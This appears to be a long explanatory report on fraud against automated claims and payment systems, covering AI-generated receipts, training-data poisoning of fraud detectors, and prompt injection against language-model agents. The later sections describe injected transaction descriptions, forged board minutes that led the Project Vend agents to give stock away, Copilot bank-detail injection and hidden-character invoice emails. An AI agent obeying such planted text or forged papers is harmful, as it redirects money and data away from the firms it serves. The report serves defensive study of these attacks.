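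| | Complaint, December 2021 | Sentencing, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | At least 78 | At least 180 |
| Claims approved | About 68 | "Dozens" |
| Amount sought | Over $2.5 million | Over $7.5 million |
| Amount lost | Over $900,000 | At least $3.4 million |

The two sets of figures are compatible. The affidavit gave the suspected loss "to date" on 78 claims that investigators had already linked to one man. The press release covers everything attributed to him by the end of the case, so its totals are better for the size of the fraud. Frank on Fraud mistakenly states that he got more than $2.5 million, which is the amount he tried to get, according to the complaint.

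More claims alone cannot explain the larger loss. In the complaint, approved claims averaged about $13,200 each. At that rate, $3.4 million would require 257 approved claims, but he filed only about 180. The average payment must have been higher in the final count, perhaps because payments on some claims had continued or because the additional claims were larger.

The complaint's approval rate of 87% (68 out of 78) covers only claims that had reached EDD. It may leave out attempts that ID.me rejected earlier, so it does not measure how often ID.me's check failed.

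ID.me also uncovered the fraud through an internal investigation, identified Jaklitsch as a suspect and referred him to federal law enforcement. According to court papers, the official investigation began in December 2020. But prosecutors said the scheme ran until December 2021, the month of his arrest, so the discovery came too late to stop much of the loss.

His other fraud involved no facial check. In July and August 2020, before the California scheme, he or his accomplices applied for federal disaster loans in the names of businesses that had not authorised the applications. The programme required little documentation, and applicants had to swear that their answers were true. The applications brought in over $1.2 million, of which he withdrew more than $777,000 in cash. He added wigs and forged licences when a system required a face, which fits the idea that attackers do only as much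 work as the checks require.

#### How often the check failed

One fraudster's success is weak evidence of the system's overall error rate, and the public figures don't include that rate. California EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment* reports that 7.8 million people started ID.me's process between October 2020 and the end of 2022. About 4.1 million completed it, 2.62 million failed and 1.1 million gave up. ID.me estimated that it had blocked 2.64 million fraudulent users.

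That estimate exceeds the number of people who failed, 2,624,336, by 14,428, so it is at least that much too high unless it also counted some people who gave up. Some honest people surely failed too, because a live interview with ID.me staff required a good internet connection, which parts of California lacked. When EDD published the assessment, it was still comparing ID.me's results with its own final decisions on claims, so the numbers of false positives and false negatives were unknown.

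### Receipts made with AI

Forging a licence takes some effort, but anyone can now make a convincing picture of a receipt with an image generator. Usually the picture contains no adversarial perturbation and supports a claim that is false but valid in form.

The most widely quoted figures come from AppZen, which sells expense-auditing software. According to Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen detected no AI-generated receipts in March 2025, but by mid-May 2026 they made up 70.8% of the fake receipts it found. *Expenses fraud how to spot an AI generated receipt* (2025), published by the British accountancy body ICAEW, cites the *Financial Times* for AppZen's finding that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of fraudulent documents in September 2025. Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts* and other outlets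 repeated the 14%, but all of them were relaying AppZen's data.

PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* presents AppZen's figure, a share of detected fake documents, as a share of all expense fraud. The dinner with the brother came with a genuine receipt, so the figure would not include it. AppZen's co-founder also said that fakes of every kind are still "an extremely small percentage" of the receipts employees submit.

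The AI-generated share of fake receipts can rise without any increase in fraud. Suppose a firm used to detect 100 fake receipts a month, all made from templates. If the same people switch to AI for 71 of them, the share rises to about 71% and the firm loses no more than before. If the 100 template fakes continue and AI fakes are added to them, the same share means about 342 fakes in total. AppZen's percentage is consistent with either case, and also with a detector that has become better at recognising AI images.

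The absolute numbers are modest. TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* reports that in those 14 months AppZen caught 1,471 AI-generated receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, for a total of $148,143. That is about $101 per receipt, $199 per employee and $851 per company. AppZen's co-founder described the pattern as many small claims "deliberately sized to slip under most companies' auto-approval thresholds". One employee submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50. The employee may well have kept them small deliberately, but lunches and taxi rides are cheap anyway, so small amounts alone don't prove that employees were trying to stay under the threshold.

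Detection software also affects the counts directly. Business Age's *AI is changing the face of expense fraud* reports that Ramp flagged over $1 million in fraudulent invoices within 90 days of introducing new detection software. Some of those invoices would presumably have gone unnoticed before, so the total doesn't show that fraud grew.

#### What employees admit

Surveys can reveal fraud that no software caught, but only if people answer truthfully. Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,000 professionally employed adults in the United States and 1,000 in the United Kingdom, which Atomik Research ran on 5–8 May 2026. Emburse sells expense software, including tools for detecting fake receipts.

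In Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026), 40% of American respondents and 29% of British respondents said they had used AI to generate a fake receipt for a business expense. The combined figure was 34%. The American 40% includes 19% who invented a purchase, 15% who inflated a real one and 6% who replaced a lost receipt for a genuine purchase. Forging a receipt is still a serious matter for an employer, but the last group's claims were legitimate, so their forgeries don't mean that the employer paid money it didn't owe.

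These percentages are hard to reconcile with AppZen's figures. If each of its 174 companies had only 100 employees who file expenses, the 745 people caught would be about 4% of them, and the companies are likely to be larger, so the true share is probably much smaller. AppZen may miss most fakes, and the survey asked whether people had ever made one, regardless of the kind of company, but the gap is still large enough to suggest that the survey figure is too high.

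Another reason to doubt the survey is that nearly one respondent in ten claimed to have built their own AI tool for making fake receipts, which seems implausible for a general sample of professionals. Emburse's two accounts of the 19% are also inconsistent. In one, these people invented a purchase, while in the other they got back more than they had spent. The stated margin of error of three percentage points covers only random sampling error, not careless answers, boasting or a misunderstood question.

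Channel Post MEA's *AI‑Generated Receipts Expose New Vulnerabilities in Corporate Travel Spend* describes a survey by SAP Concur, which sells expense software. In the survey, 67% of chief financial officers and 78% of travel managers thought employees in their organisation were likely to falsify travel expenses with AI, but only about one respondent in ten knew of it happening. The article attributes the great majority of incorrect expense reports to mistakes, not fraud.

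#### What fraud investigators record

*Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, offers a less commercial comparison. The association's members described 2,402 cases they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, all involving fraud by employees, managers or owners. Expense reimbursement fraud occurred in 306 of the cases, or 13%. The median loss in those 306 cases was $36,000, and the fraud typically lasted 18 months before anyone detected it.

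ACFE puts the typical loss from expense fraud at $1,900 a month, or about 13 of the $150 dinners at the invented firm. Fewer than five employees committing fraud at that rate would account for the firm's entire monthly loss of $9,000. Someone submitting fake receipts of AppZen's average size would need about 356 of them to reach $36,000. The two sources evidently cover different parts of the problem, since software flags single receipts while companies call in investigators when losses have become large.

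The ways in which the offenders hid their frauds were mostly ordinary:

| Concealment method | Share of all 2,402 cases |
|---|---|
| Created false physical documents | 39% |
| Altered physical documents | 33% |
| Created false electronic documents or files | 28% |
| Altered electronic documents or files | 28% |
| None | 11% |

ACFE's list has no category for AI, so an AI-generated receipt would be counted among the false documents. The cases also end in September 2025, when AppZen's share was still 14%. An expense fraud discovered in that period after running for 18 months began before AppZen had detected any AI receipts. The report therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the rise in 2026, but it does show that false paperwork was a common method before image generators made it easy.

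Investigators who don't work for detector sellers offer some support for the rise. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* reports that they are finding AI-generated receipts and other false documents, though it gives no count. It also warns that a language model can produce a long paper trail for a supplier that doesn't exist. That could cost more than fake meal receipts, because invoices are for larger amounts and consistent documents may pass several checks at once.

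### Photographs of damage

Online shops face a similar problem when customers send a photograph of a broken item and ask for a refund. An image generator or editor can add a crack to a picture of an undamaged mug. The picture has no total, tax or merchant's name to cross-check, so some of the checks that work on receipts don't work here. The shop's records show that the customer received the mug, but not what condition it arrived in.

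The shop could get better evidence by asking for the mug back. Suppose the mug costs $30 and a return costs the shop $12 in postage and handling. Returns for 1,000 damage claims would cost $12,000. If 3% of the claims are false, refunding those costs only $900, so it makes sense to pay without seeing the mug. Returns would cover their cost only if at least 40% of the claims were false, assuming that they exposed or deterred every false one. For a $600 phone with the same return cost, the threshold is 2%.

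A shop that never asks for returns will detect only the clumsy false photographs, such as those showing the same crack on two different orders, and will record the rest as ordinary breakages. AppZen's and Emburse's figures cover business expenses, so they can't be used to estimate how common false damage claims are.

### Fraud that leaves no record

The shop's difficulty applies to every source in this section. A record of caught fraud misrepresents the methods in use whenever some methods are easier to catch than others. If attackers use a rare method A and a common method B, then

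recorded ratio of A to B = true ratio of A to B × (chance of catching A ÷ chance of catching B)

Suppose ten of the invented firm's 200 illegitimate claims each month are adversarial perturbations and the other 190 are plain lies. The model stops one of the ten and 139 of the 190, which keeps the total at 140. Perturbations then make up 5% of all illegitimate claims, 0.7% of those the firm stopped, and 15% of the 60 it paid. An analyst who studied only the stopped claims, as the phishing researchers studied only the uncertain pages, would conclude that almost nobody uses perturbation.

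Court cases have a different bias, towards people who use the same method many times. Jaklitsch repeatedly used similar disguises and one postal address, which made the claims easy to connect and the loss large enough to prosecute. Someone who carefully forged one licence and filed one claim probably wouldn't appear in any press release. Records also lag behind new methods, such as hiding instructions in an invoice for a language model to read, because investigators first have to know what to look for.

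ACFE warns that the true extent of fraud "may never be fully measurable". Tips led to the discovery of 43% of its cases, and automated monitoring to only 3%. Tips are probably less useful for finding attacks on machine-learning components, because a colleague who could report that a dinner guest was somebody's brother is unlikely to know that an altered photograph changed a risk score.

Random audits of paid claims would give a fairer sample. If the invented firm carefully checked 5% of its 17,000 automatic payments each month, it would expect to examine three of the 60 illegitimate ones. It would have about a 37% chance each month of examining at least one of the nine successful perturbations, and would almost certainly examine one within a year.

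Recognising the attack would be harder, because the auditor would find a false claim with a low score, which could also be an ordinary model error. An earlier version of the claim, or a series of nearly identical submissions before it, could show that someone had tested ways to get past the model. An attacker who did all the testing on a substitute model would have left neither in the firm's records.

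## How approved fraud changes the next version of the model

Firms retrain their models from time to time because prices, staff and fraud methods change. The training data usually consists of recent claims and what the firm decided about them. At the invented firm, the data includes the 60 illegitimate claims a month that the current model wrongly approved. Unless an auditor examines one of these claims, its record looks the same as an honest claim's.

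The firm pays a fraudulent claim because the model gave it a low fraud score. Nobody questions the payment, so the claim enters the training data with the label "legitimate". The next version of the model learns from that label and gives similar claims lower scores. The firm then pays more of them without review, and they enter the training data as legitimate too.

### Which claims get a true label

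Researchers call labels selective when a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a company that made very small loans. It had repayment records only for the applicants its loan officers approved, so it couldn't tell whether the others would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases that person.

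In card fraud, the bank mainly lacks reliable labels for payments it blocked. According to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), nobody verifies a payment blocked as fraud, while the bank eventually learns whether a payment that went through was fraudulent. Learning this depends on cardholders, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some of them rarely check their statements.

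Approved expense claims usually don't get a label from a person. Reviewers label the claims that the model holds back, but the firm is the victim of any fraud it approves, so no cardholder will call to report a personal dinner claimed as a business expense. Of the invented firm's 20,000 claims a month, reviewers label 3,000, and the other 17,000 have only the model's own decision as a label.

Even fraud that is eventually discovered can go undetected for a long time. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this delay a "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, but confirming a suspected problem with the model can take six months or longer. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025) found that half of the recorded violations in one of its datasets had gone undetected for at least two years, and half of those in two others for at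 least one year. It treats a "non-fraud" label as reliable only after eight years. Expense fraud typically lasted 18 months in the ACFE's cases, so a firm that retrains monthly would train about 18 versions of its model on one offender's claims before discovering the fraud.

The records contain very little information about whether unchecked payments were fraudulent. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) proved that without some assumption about the missing labels, no calculation can put a limit on the current risk of automatic approval. The proof compares two worlds with identical records, one where every approved claim still awaiting a label is honest and one where every such claim is false. Random audits of approved claims can supply some of the missing labels, but Deng still needs an assumption about how quickly fraud changes between the audit and today.

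### Forty false claims of one type

The 60 missed claims are only 0.35% of the firm's automatic payments. If the claims had nothing in common, so few wrong labels would probably do little harm.

Suppose instead that 40 of them belong to one narrow type, such as client dinners for two at restaurants near the office, and that the firm also pays 100 true claims of this type. Then 40 of the 140 claims, or 29%, are false. Reviewing all 140 would cost $280 and, with the perfect reviewers assumed earlier, save $6,000. But the training data records none of the 40 as false, so the firm can't tell from it that the review is worth doing.

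Suppose a very simple model estimates the chance of fraud by counting claims, and starts with an assumed count of 100 claims of this type, one of them false. A three-minute review costs $2, so reviewing a $150 claim is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 2/150, or 1.33%. The starting estimate is 1%, so the firm pays without a review. A warning sign that triples the estimate to 3%, such as a bill far above the employee's usual one, would make a review worthwhile.

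| Claims added to the training data | Estimated chance of fraud | With the warning sign | What the firm does when the sign is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/100 = 1% | 3% | Review |
| The 100 true claims | 1/200 = 0.5% | 1.5% | Review |
| All 140, labelled legitimate | 1/240 = 0.42% | 1.25% | Pay |
| All 140, labelled correctly | 41/240 = 17% | 51% | Review |

After one month, the 40 wrong labels are enough to get a suspicious claim paid. With correct labels, the firm would have reviewed every claim of this type, whether or not it had the sign. Real models use more refined methods than this simple count, but they are trained on the same labels.

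It matters a great deal how the missed fraud is distributed. Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*, studied firms in the Greek energy market, where the tax authority has confirmed fraud only at some of the firms it audited. They treat the remaining firms as unlabelled, not as honest. If every fraud has the same chance η of going unrecorded, then

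recorded fraud rate = (1 − η) × true fraud rate

and the order of the risks stays the same. With η at 30%, types of claim with true fraud rates of 10% and 2% would show 7% and 1.4%. A model trained on those records would underestimate both risks but still rank them correctly. The dinners near the office break this rule because the firm missed all the fraud in that type. Their true rate is 29% and their recorded rate is zero, so they rank below a type with a true rate of 2%.

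Estimating η is hard even when the rule holds. In an artificial example where a third of the frauds were hidden, the method of Bourazas and colleagues estimated the share at 23%, with a plausible range from 6% to 36%. The method still ranked firms usefully. The tax authority had already reinspected two of the six highest-scoring firms and found both noncompliant.

Testing the new model on held-out claims won't expose the problem if their labels come from the same process. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on simulated company data, includes an example. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to decide which of 308 couriers were stealing orders. As the instructions recommended, it used a risk engine's past decisions and the confirmed theft cases as labels. The model it built scored 0.932, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guesswork. But the score measured agreement with a history that was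 "reliable in one direction only", and the evidence that separated thieves from unlucky couriers was elsewhere in the company's data. Similarly, a model that approves all 140 dinners would score perfectly on them.

### Contamination by accident and on purpose

Biarese points out in *AdvBench*, a thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, that any successful evasion of a periodically retrained fraud detector also poisons it. The employee who claimed for dinner with a brother has therefore contaminated the training data, without intending to and probably without knowing that the firm retrains its model.

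An attacker who deliberately poisons the model submits claims partly to influence its next version, and holds back more valuable claims until that version is in use. The attacker needs to know that the system retrains, that it counts unchallenged payments as legitimate, and roughly which features it uses, but doesn't need access to the labels. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, distinguishes poisoning that changes labels from poisoning that changes the features of the records. A claimant can directly change only the features, but the firm supplies the wrong label when it pays a fraudulent claim.

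The attacker also needs many false claims and the time to file them. In the counting example, it took 140 records to lower the estimate from 1% to 0.42%. An employee who files ten claims a month would need 14 months to supply that many alone. If each false claim has a 10% chance of exposure after payment, as in the first section, the chance that all 140 go unnoticed is about one in 2.5 million. If the chance of exposure is only 1% per claim, the chance that all 140 go unnoticed is still only 24%.

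True claims carry no such risk and lower the estimate just as well. In the example, most of the records that lowered it came from honest colleagues. An attacker who picks a type of claim that many people file truthfully may therefore need to do little poisoning, although a common type also gives the firm more chances to notice something odd.

### The Milan experiments

Biarese's thesis is one of a series of studies from the Politecnico di Milano, which also produced the bank-transfer evasion attacks described earlier. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) is the main study of poisoning and predates the use of language models to approve expenses. It used the same kind of data as the evasion attacks, about a million real transfers from an Italian bank with added frauds, most of them artificial.

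The imagined thief can send transfers from the accounts of 30 customers. The thief again uses a substitute detector to choose the transfers, starting with modest ones that resemble each customer's own. Accepted transfers enter the bank's training data as legitimate, and the thief gradually raises the amounts as the bank retrains every one or two weeks. Once the bank detects one fraud against a customer, it protects that account.

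Over two simulated months, a thief with limited knowledge of the detector stole between €41,995 and €388,342, although the bank detected the attack on 53% to 91% of the victims. A thief who knew everything about the detector stole between €213,026 and €1,029,231 and was never caught.

Paladini and colleagues also tested a countermeasure. The bank takes real transfers, keeps the amount and time, which a thief can imitate, and changes details such as the recipient and the internet connection, which a thief can't easily match. It labels the altered transfers that its detector misses as fraud and trains on them before any attack happens. The table shows the amounts stolen, averaged over cautious, medium and greedy attack strategies, with retraining every two weeks.

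| Detector | Thief knows nothing: before → after countermeasure | Thief knows everything: before → after countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €53,000 → €49,000 | €274,000 → €207,000 |
| Random forest | €55,000 → €4,000 | €294,000 → €89,000 |
| XGBoost | €187,000 → €1,000 | €424,000 → €102,000 |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 → €63,000 | €673,000 → €295,000 |
| Neural network | €267,000 → €114,000 | €502,000 → €326,000 |
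| Support vector machine (separates the classes with a boundary) | €291,000 → €25,000 | €920,000 → €247,000 |

According to the paper's abstract, the countermeasure can reduce the stolen amount by up to 100%. With retraining every two weeks, the reduction reached 100% in five of the 36 combinations of detector, strategy and limited knowledge, four with XGBoost and one with the random forest. Against a fully informed thief, the reduction was between 18% and 84%. In one case with the active learning system, the thief stole 32% more than without the countermeasure.

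Even in the best case, the bank must start with clean training data and know in advance how such attacks work. The countermeasure mostly stops a thief's first attempts and is less effective after one succeeds. It also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. At the invented firm, that would send roughly 380 to 2,370 more legitimate claims to reviewers each month, at a cost of about $760 to $4,700.

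The study is good evidence that approved fraud makes further fraud easier, but weaker evidence that retraining is the reason. None of its four experiments includes a detector that never retrains. The accepted thefts were only about 0.01% to 0.04% of the bank's transactions, which is very little to shift a model shared by all customers. They also changed the customer's history immediately. After one accepted transfer, for example, the thief's account was no longer a new recipient, and several features measured whether the recipient was new. Weekly and two-weekly retraining gave much the same results, except that a fully informed thief stole almost twice as much from the neural network when it retrained weekly.

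*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft security guidance by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), recommended removing suspicious outliers from training data. The Milan experiments with limited knowledge cast doubt on this common defence. Two outlier-detection methods gave no consistent benefit, with effects on the amount stolen ranging from a 32% decrease to a 46% increase. The thief's transfers were designed to look ordinary, so there was little for an outlier detector to find.

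### Newer results on tables of data

More recent experiments assume that the attacker can tamper with the training data directly. In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025), poisoning cut a model's detection rate for fraudulent insurance claims from 88% to 47% and its overall accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. A firm with reliable test labels would notice a drop that large.

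A targeted attack can be almost invisible. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) tested one on tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model that needs no retraining for each task. The model receives a table of past cases with their outcomes, called the context, and uses it to predict the outcome of a new case. To make the model get one particular case wrong, the attacker adds exact copies of that case, labeled with the wrong outcome, to a context of at most 2,400 rows.

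Across 30 public datasets, one such copy reversed 53% of one foundation model's correct predictions and 65% of another's. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%, respectively. On the other cases, the models' performance changed by an average of at most 0.001, on the same scale as the couriers' 0.932, so monitoring overall performance would not have revealed the attack. Copies with the right label reversed almost no predictions, which shows that the wrong label caused the effect.

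Models that need training were also vulnerable, but to very different degrees. One false copy reversed 98.7% of correct predictions for a random forest, 52% for CatBoost (another method based on decision trees) and 1.8% for logistic regression. Logistic regression resisted the attack best but was the least accurate model without an attack.

These results don't transfer directly to expense claims, because Alparslan's attacker can write to the table, while a claimant first has to get a false claim paid. But someone who files nearly the same false dinner claim every month comes close to this attack once the first claim is paid, because the data then contains a near-copy of the next claim labelled "legitimate". In the experiment, checking for exact duplicates found every poisoned row and also flagged 2% of ordinary cases. It would miss a dinner claim with a different date and a slightly different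 total.

### How likely is deliberate poisoning?

Few attackers may bother with poisoning if a firm retrains only once a year on labels that people have checked. Deliberate poisoning also appears to be rare. The studies above staged their attacks as experiments, and none of the recorded frauds in the previous section involved it. Marshall and colleagues called poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning because of the lack of standard defences and the use of untrusted public data, not because they had counted incidents. However, a successful poisoning would look like a model slowly getting worse, so a firm might never investigate it as an attack.

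The two safeguards are weaker than they sound. People at the invented firm check labels only for the 3,000 claims that the model sends them. Those claims include none of the 140 dinners near the office, so training only on human-checked labels would give the model no information about such dinners.

Slower retraining gives the firm more time to discover fraud before the model is trained on it. If the firm waited 18 months before counting an unchallenged payment as legitimate, it could correct the labels for perhaps half of the expense frauds that anyone eventually discovers. But the training data would omit the last 18 months of honest spending, and waiting can't correct the labels of fraudulent claims that nobody ever investigates. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) draws the same distinction between labels that are merely late, which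 make a firm's estimate of its model's performance out of date, and labels whose arrival depends on the model's decisions, which bias the estimate.

Some newer systems also remove the delay. A tabular foundation model can read its context from a database that staff and software update all day, so a false record affects the next prediction. Alparslan points out that the attacker can then delete the record, and that nobody can reconstruct why the model approved the claim unless the firm has logged the context behind each decision.

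## When a language model reads the documents and acts on them

A false claim can be enough to mislead a language model, even if the attacker hasn't put a false record into its data. A firm gives the model its policy in ordinary words, such as "approve invoices that match a purchase order", and the model receives those words and the invoice as one sequence of text. If the invoice also contains an instruction, the model may follow it. Prompt injection is text placed in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction.

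Developers try to keep the firm's instructions separate from a document's text by marking where the document begins and ends, and by training the model to rank the instructions above anything in the document. But the model learns this ranking as a tendency from examples, and nothing enforces it the way a database rejects letters in a date field. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a product page from a seller of email security, answers "Not currently" to the question of whether anyone can fully prevent prompt injection.

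The output also differs. The three-feature model described earlier could only return a number. An agent, meaning a language model that can take actions through tools, may return a payment order, a changed supplier record or an email to a colleague. An attacker can therefore ask an agent to make a payment to a chosen account, instead of only trying to get a low score from a classifier.

### One invoice, step by step

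Suppose the invented firm gives an agent its supplier invoices. One of them, from the three-way match example, is for 100 chairs at $80 each, but only 90 arrived.

| Step | What the agent reads | Who wrote it | What outside text could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The email and the attached PDF | Anyone who knows the address | Whether the agent treats the message as a new invoice or as part of an earlier conversation |
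| Extraction | The PDF's text, including any that people can't see | The sender | The amount, due date and bank account |
| Supplier lookup | The supplier record, old emails, perhaps a website | Staff, the supplier and strangers | Which account the agent takes to be the supplier's |
| Matching | The purchase order and delivery record | The buyer and the warehouse | Whether the agent accepts an excuse for the ten missing chairs |
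| Approval | The agent's notes from the earlier steps | The agent | Anything that an earlier document changed |
| Payment | The approved amount and account | The agent | The sum, the date and the recipient |
| Filing | A note for next time | The agent | How the agent treats this supplier's later invoices |

The sender can't alter the figures of 100 and 90 in the firm's own records, but an agent might accept a claim in the invoice that the other ten chairs went to a different office. This weakens the three-way match, because an agent that reads all three documents together may let the invoice affect how it interprets the other two. If ordinary code multiplies 90 by $80 instead, no sentence in the invoice can change the result.

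By the approval step, text from outside the firm may look like the firm's own. If the agent has written "bank details confirmed" in its notes, a person or program that reads the notes later can't tell that the only confirmation came from the invoice. The expense workflow lost information in a similar way when it replaced a score of 29 with the word "approved".

Outside text can also arrive in a record that the firm regards as independent. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Testers from the security company Blue41 sent a customer €0.02 and put an instruction in the transfer's description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a false request to log in again. The request appeared inside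 the bank's app, where a customer would have little reason to doubt it.

bunq had filters against such text, but the testers had worded theirs to resemble ordinary transaction data. The bank has since fixed the fault, and Blue41 checked the fix. The assistant only displayed a message, so the test doesn't show that anyone could have made it move money. It does show that a bank record is only partly independent. The bank vouches for the amount, the date and the account, while the sender writes the description. An agent that compares invoices with a bank feed usually needs only the first three.

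### Three jobs in one agent

An agent violates segregation of duties if it can turn an email into a payable invoice, approve the invoice and schedule the payment. When a clerk, a manager and a cashier each handle one of these steps, a fraudster who deceives the clerk still has to get past the other two. If one agent handles all three, the fraudster needs it to follow only one instruction.

Suppose an injected instruction succeeds against a model 3% of the time. An attack that needed three checkers to fail independently would succeed about once in 37,000 attempts (0.03³), while an attack on one agent with all three powers would succeed about once in 33.

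Giving the jobs to three separate agents formally restores the rule. But if all three run on the same model and read the same invoice, wording that works on one will probably work on the others, so the true figure could be much closer to one in 33.

*Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices, and the company later added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to supervise it as chief executive. Cash refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to give customers lenient terms, but granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. Anthropic noted that the two agents shared many blind spots, as one would expect of agents running on the same model.

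The company also let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* try to break the shop. In the newspaper's account, which the Greek outlet To Vima republished, an earlier version without a supervisor gave away nearly all its stock and fell more than $1,000 into debt. The version supervised by Cash resisted at first. Then a reporter produced a PDF about the business's legal form, along with forged board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Cash's power to approve anything and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told Cash, and Cash accepted the news after the two agents discussed it. Everything in the shop was then free again.

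These papers were ordinary forgeries and needed no hidden text. A call to Andon Labs, the startup that had set up the shop, would have exposed them, but the agents had only the papers and each other's opinion to judge by.

The experiment is weak evidence of how often a current agent would fail, because the reporters were trying to cause trouble, the chat channel had nearly 70 people in it, and the models date from 2025. Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the long conversation history might have made the agent lose track of its instructions, and an Anthropic manager said the model had fewer safeguards than the ones its customers use. Still, the experiment clearly shows that one false document can defeat both an agent and its supervisor. Anthropic had more success with routine measures. It made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and in its own shop it never gave the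 agent a payment interface, so a person had to confirm each purchase.

### A supplier's bank details in Copilot

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, presented the best-known demonstration of payment fraud through a language model. The target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files.

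In the attack described in *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'* (Lazzaro, 2024), the attacker sends an employee an email that presents the attacker's bank details as those of a company the employee trusts. When the employee later asks Copilot for that company's details, Copilot finds the email, and the employee sends the money to the attacker's account. The attacker doesn't need to break into any mailbox. According to TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024), the employee doesn't have to open the email, because Copilot searches unopened messages too.

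Copilot could also make the false answer look well sourced. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes an answer that gave the attacker's account number but cited a reputable file. A careful employee who saw the file's name might have felt no need to open it. MITRE catalogued the case as a hijacked financial transaction, but it was a proof of concept and no company lost money. Copilot could not make payments, so an employee still had to make the transfer, which gave the firm one more chance to notice the fraud.

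In 2024, Microsoft said it was working with Bargury on the weaknesses. Zenity later reported a related attack on agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, in which an agent sent customer data to an attacker. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) says Microsoft fixed that problem in late April 2025 and that the method was the same as the year before. An article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, confirms that the reported injections no longer work. Its testing suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a filter that recognises them. According to the article, this is insufficient because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in too many other ways.

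Researchers keep finding similar faults. TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* describes a flaw that let an attacker extract company data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) describes another that needed one click on a link. Microsoft fixed both flaws, which exposed data rather than money. However, a list of pending invoices could help an attacker forge one.

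Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) shows how useful an AI assistant can be to attackers who have already taken over a chief executive's mailbox. In the demonstration, they asked Copilot about recent financial activity. Copilot, which had the executive's access, found a wire transfer of $247,500 awaiting final approval. They then had it draft a message to the finance team, in the executive's style, asking for a change of bank account. IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test* adds that forwarding rules in the mailbox intercepted confirmation messages.

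The attackers gave their instructions as the user, without any injection, so a model that perfectly ignored commands in documents would still have helped them. The remaining defence was the finance team, which could have telephoned the executive.

### The $88,000 invoices

On October 22, 2026, Sublime Security observed criminals using prompt injection in an invoice fraud. It published its account four days later as *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the messages in detail.

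To a human reader, the emails looked like a familiar kind of invoice fraud. Each asked for about $88,000 on behalf of a real North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the target firm, usually wrote to its financial controller, and included an invented chain of earlier replies. The emails said that a 10% discount, worth $8,800, was about to expire.

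The messages also contained an instruction in characters that email programs don't display but software can read as letters. It told an agent to forward the email and its PDF, unchanged, to an address at the target firm, apparently in the hope that the invoice would reach accounts payable. The attackers didn't ask for a payment or a change of bank details because they only needed the invoice to come from the controller's own mailbox. A clerk could easily take that as a sign that the controller had read and approved it.

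Trent does not report any agent obeying the hidden text. When Sublime tried the message on several models, some never mentioned the text, some included it in their summary of the email, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. These tests show that the text reached some models, but not that an agent in a real company forwarded the invoice.

One source claims that agents have paid criminals. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. Criminals hid instructions in websites, which, according to the entry, caused agents to make unauthorised payments and led to financial losses. But the entry's summary is AI-generated, so it is poor evidence that any agent sent money, although it is good evidence that the campaigns existed.

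#### What the invisible characters were mostly for

Criminals had used the same characters on a far larger scale earlier in the year, for a simpler purpose. In September 2026, Microsoft reported on a search of customers' email for hidden instructions to AI systems. Its detection rule matched about 21,000 messages on February 8 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Volumes stayed high on weekdays for about three months, peaking at 2.37 million messages in a day, and fell close to zero at weekends.

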